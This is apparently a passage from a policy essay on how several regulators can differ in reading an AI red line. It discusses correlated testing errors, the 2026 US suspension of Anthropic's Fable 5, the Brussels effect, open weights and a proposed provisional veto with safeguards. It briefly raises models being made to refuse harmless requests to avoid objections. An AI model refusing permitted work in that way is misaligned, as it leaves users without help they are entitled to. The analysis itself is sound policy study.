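The assumption most likely to fail is that the bodies err independently. Suppose that for half of all models, the three bodies rely on one common test and so reach the same verdict, with the error rates of a single body. If a single body's decision is enough to bar a model, 10.4 per cent of dangerous models pass, compared with 0.8 per cent under full independence, and the bodies still wrongly bar 18.6 per cent of safe ones. Three independent bodies voting by majority would pass the same share of dangerous models and bar far fewer safe ones.

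When a developer needs clearance from only one body, a common test lowers the share of dangerous models that pass from 48.8 to 34.4 per cent, because the developer has fewer chances of finding a body that errs in its favour. If the bodies share a test for every model, all the rules perform like a single reviewer.

Some sharing of test results is already likely. In May 2026, the US federal AI testing centre announced evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central. Foreign regulators that relied on the centre's results would repeat its mistakes. A shared reading of the red line would also spread mistakes. If every body tests models only with their safeguards on, all of them will miss a model that becomes dangerous when users get around those safeguards.

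### The home government's power to stop a model

In June 2026, the US government showed that one state can stop a model worldwide. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, the more capable model on which Fable is built. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), Anthropic said it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals alone, so it shut both models down for everyone.

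The dispute involved a similar question of meaning, although the order did not apply a published red line. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that someone may have found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that blocking every model with such a weakness would halt new releases across the industry. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in its reading, but the government had published no standard for checking either account.

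The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what the company had changed to meet the government's concerns. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved customers at the government's request.

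The United States could do this because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on computers it controls. Approval from Brussels or Tokyo would not have brought Fable back. For models like these, the home government's reading sets the minimum restrictions worldwide. Other governments can add stricter rules for their own markets, but they cannot release a model the home government has stopped or block an allowed model outside those markets.

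### How far strict foreign rules spread

Some scholars think a large market can influence developers beyond its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's record of setting standards that companies follow worldwide. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies outside the EU voluntarily comply with EU rules, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

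A strict rule in one place is more likely to shape what a company does elsewhere if offering different versions in different places is costly. A rule about training data can spread this way because training a second model for one market is expensive, but a rule about who may use a model spreads less easily because a developer can block users by country.

Developers have often delayed or withheld models in some jurisdictions while releasing them in others. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection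 law.

The EU and Britain have broadly similar data protection laws, so the difference between them is useful evidence on divergent readings. GovAI attributes the larger EU figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. The stricter approach kept models out of the EU but not out of Britain or the United States. The study cannot show how often developers changed a model worldwide to satisfy European regulators, because such a model would appear as released on time.

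Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from the EU or Britain. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be the greater obstacle. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models were not yet enforceable during the period it studied.

A dispute over Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, shows why motives are hard to establish. In June 2026, Apple said it would leave the assistant out of its next iPhone and iPad software in the EU, although Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) promised it to European users of Macs and Vision headsets. Apple blamed the European Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels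 blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), a Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the act prevented the launch and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption.

CEPA, an American think tank, notes that many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying products to make a political point. A withheld product therefore does not prove that the law forbade it. Withholding a product also does not keep every user away. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI kept its Sora video generator out of the EU and Britain, guides appeared online explaining how to get around the block.

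The evidence for the de jure effect is mixed. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) credits the EU's framework with inspiring legislation in Canada, Brazil and Japan. But Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and the law Japan passed that year contains no fines. Texas's version of the EU's ban on social scoring is narrower than the original, so similar wording does not guarantee an equally strict rule.

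The EU has also postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, under a regulation in force since July 2026, according to *MARLA* (2026). Experts quoted in University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* call recent changes a "partial retreat". The Act's prohibitions already apply, but governments that expect strict rules to spread from Europe cannot assume Europe will keep them.

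### Forum shopping and published weights

Forum shopping means choosing the court or country most likely to decide in one's favour. The AI Act limits the simplest version, because it covers some companies established outside the EU, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains. A developer that wants European customers therefore cannot escape the Act just by moving its headquarters, although it can leave the European market.

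When a developer publishes a model's weights, the laxest reading governs the whole world, even if every other regulator has barred the model. The developer needs only one country that lets it put the files online, and people elsewhere can then download, copy and run them. A strict government can punish companies on its territory that offer the model, but it can't recall the copies.

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes a more hopeful scenario in which developers of open models release them more responsibly to protect their reputation and access to markets. These concerns could restrain a company that wants to sell services in Europe, but would do little to restrain a developer with no European business to lose, and one such developer is enough for the laxest reading to govern in practice.

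States can exploit divided authority too. *The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007) describes fragmentation as partly a deliberate strategy of powerful states. It argues that narrow institutions give weaker states fewer chances to form coalitions across issues, and that overlapping mandates make the system hard to repair. It adds that powerful states avoid responsibility for the system's failures because nobody appears to have designed it.

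Benvenisti and Downs wrote before modern AI, and rules can fragment without anyone planning it. But they identify a weakness in the pluralist hope that competing institutions will correct one another. A government that hosts leading developers benefits from a system in which foreign readings cannot bind it. It can stop a model abroad for its own security, as the United States did in June, and still refuse to stop another model that worries everyone else.

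### Letting the strictest reading hold provisionally

A treaty could make the strictest reading govern temporarily. If a designated body found that a model crossed the red line, the developer could not widen access to it anywhere until the bodies had consulted. They would then decide by majority. A duty to consult before clearing a model that another regulator has refused is weaker, because each regulator can still clear the model for itself afterwards.

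In the three-body example, exactly one body objects to 9.6 per cent of dangerous models and 24.3 per cent of safe ones, and an immediate majority vote would release all of these. Suppose the bodies instead pause to consult, and consultation persuades the majority to bar half of those dangerous models but also a tenth of those safe ones. The share of dangerous models that pass falls from 10.4 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of safe models permanently barred rises from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. Another 21.9 per cent of safe models are released late. If consultation never changed anyone's mind, the pause would only delay releases, so its value depends on the evidence the bodies exchange.

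The rule would also give rivals a temporary veto. China could object to every strong American model and the United States to every strong Chinese one, each gaining time for its own companies. Developers might respond by making models refuse harmless requests to avoid any objection. Anthropic acknowledged that many users already found Fable's safeguards too broad.

Delay can make people less safe as well as cost money. Models that find software flaws help defenders repair them, and models that analyze pathogens can help vaccine researchers. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes one such delay. A general pause could keep many more defenders waiting while attackers used other models.

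Several safeguards would limit these costs:

- Only a few bodies with their own testing staff may object. An objection lapses after 30 days, or after 90 if the developer wants to publish the weights, and the bodies must vote before then.
- The objecting body publishes its reading and its test results at once, without details that would help an attacker. Anthropic says the June order gave no specific details of the government's concern.
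- Within ten days, reviewers from neither the objecting country nor the developer's country check whether the evidence could support the objection. If it could not, they end the pause.
- Evaluators and approved defenders keep the access they already have.
- A body loses the power to object for a year if reviewers reject three of its objections.

These rules would make abuse harder, but they need reviewers whom both rivals trust and a default for tied votes. A tie should prevent the developer from publishing weights but allow access through its servers.

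### The biological-weapons model

In the hypothetical dispute over biological weapons, the national regulator and the court permit the model, while the safety institute and the treaty body prohibit it. The developer could not release the model if one body's prohibition were enough to block it, but could if one body's permission were enough to allow it. A majority vote would be tied two to two.

If the institute can only publish its findings and the treaty body's readings do not bind states, the laxer readings prevail by default, because the regulator is the only one of the four bodies that supervises releases and it has no objection.

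All four bodies also rely on the same experiment. If the harmless laboratory task is a poor substitute for making a weapon, all four verdicts rest on the same error, and their disagreement over "substantial" will not reveal it. Another institute should therefore repeat the experiment with a different task during the pause.

The provisional rule would need to use the word "deployment" carefully. On the institute's reading, the developer has already deployed the model because its staff use it. Enforcing that reading literally would also end the evaluation by the 40 outside biologists when the bodies need its results. The pause should instead freeze access at its current level.

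If testers got around the safeguards during the 30 days, the regulator would probably change its vote and create a majority against release. If the safeguards held, the vote would stay tied and the developer could offer the model to the public through its own servers.

The regulator would vote with the institute and the treaty body against publishing the weights, because its clearance depends on the safeguards. If one clearance were enough, the court's reading alone would let the developer release the weights worldwide.
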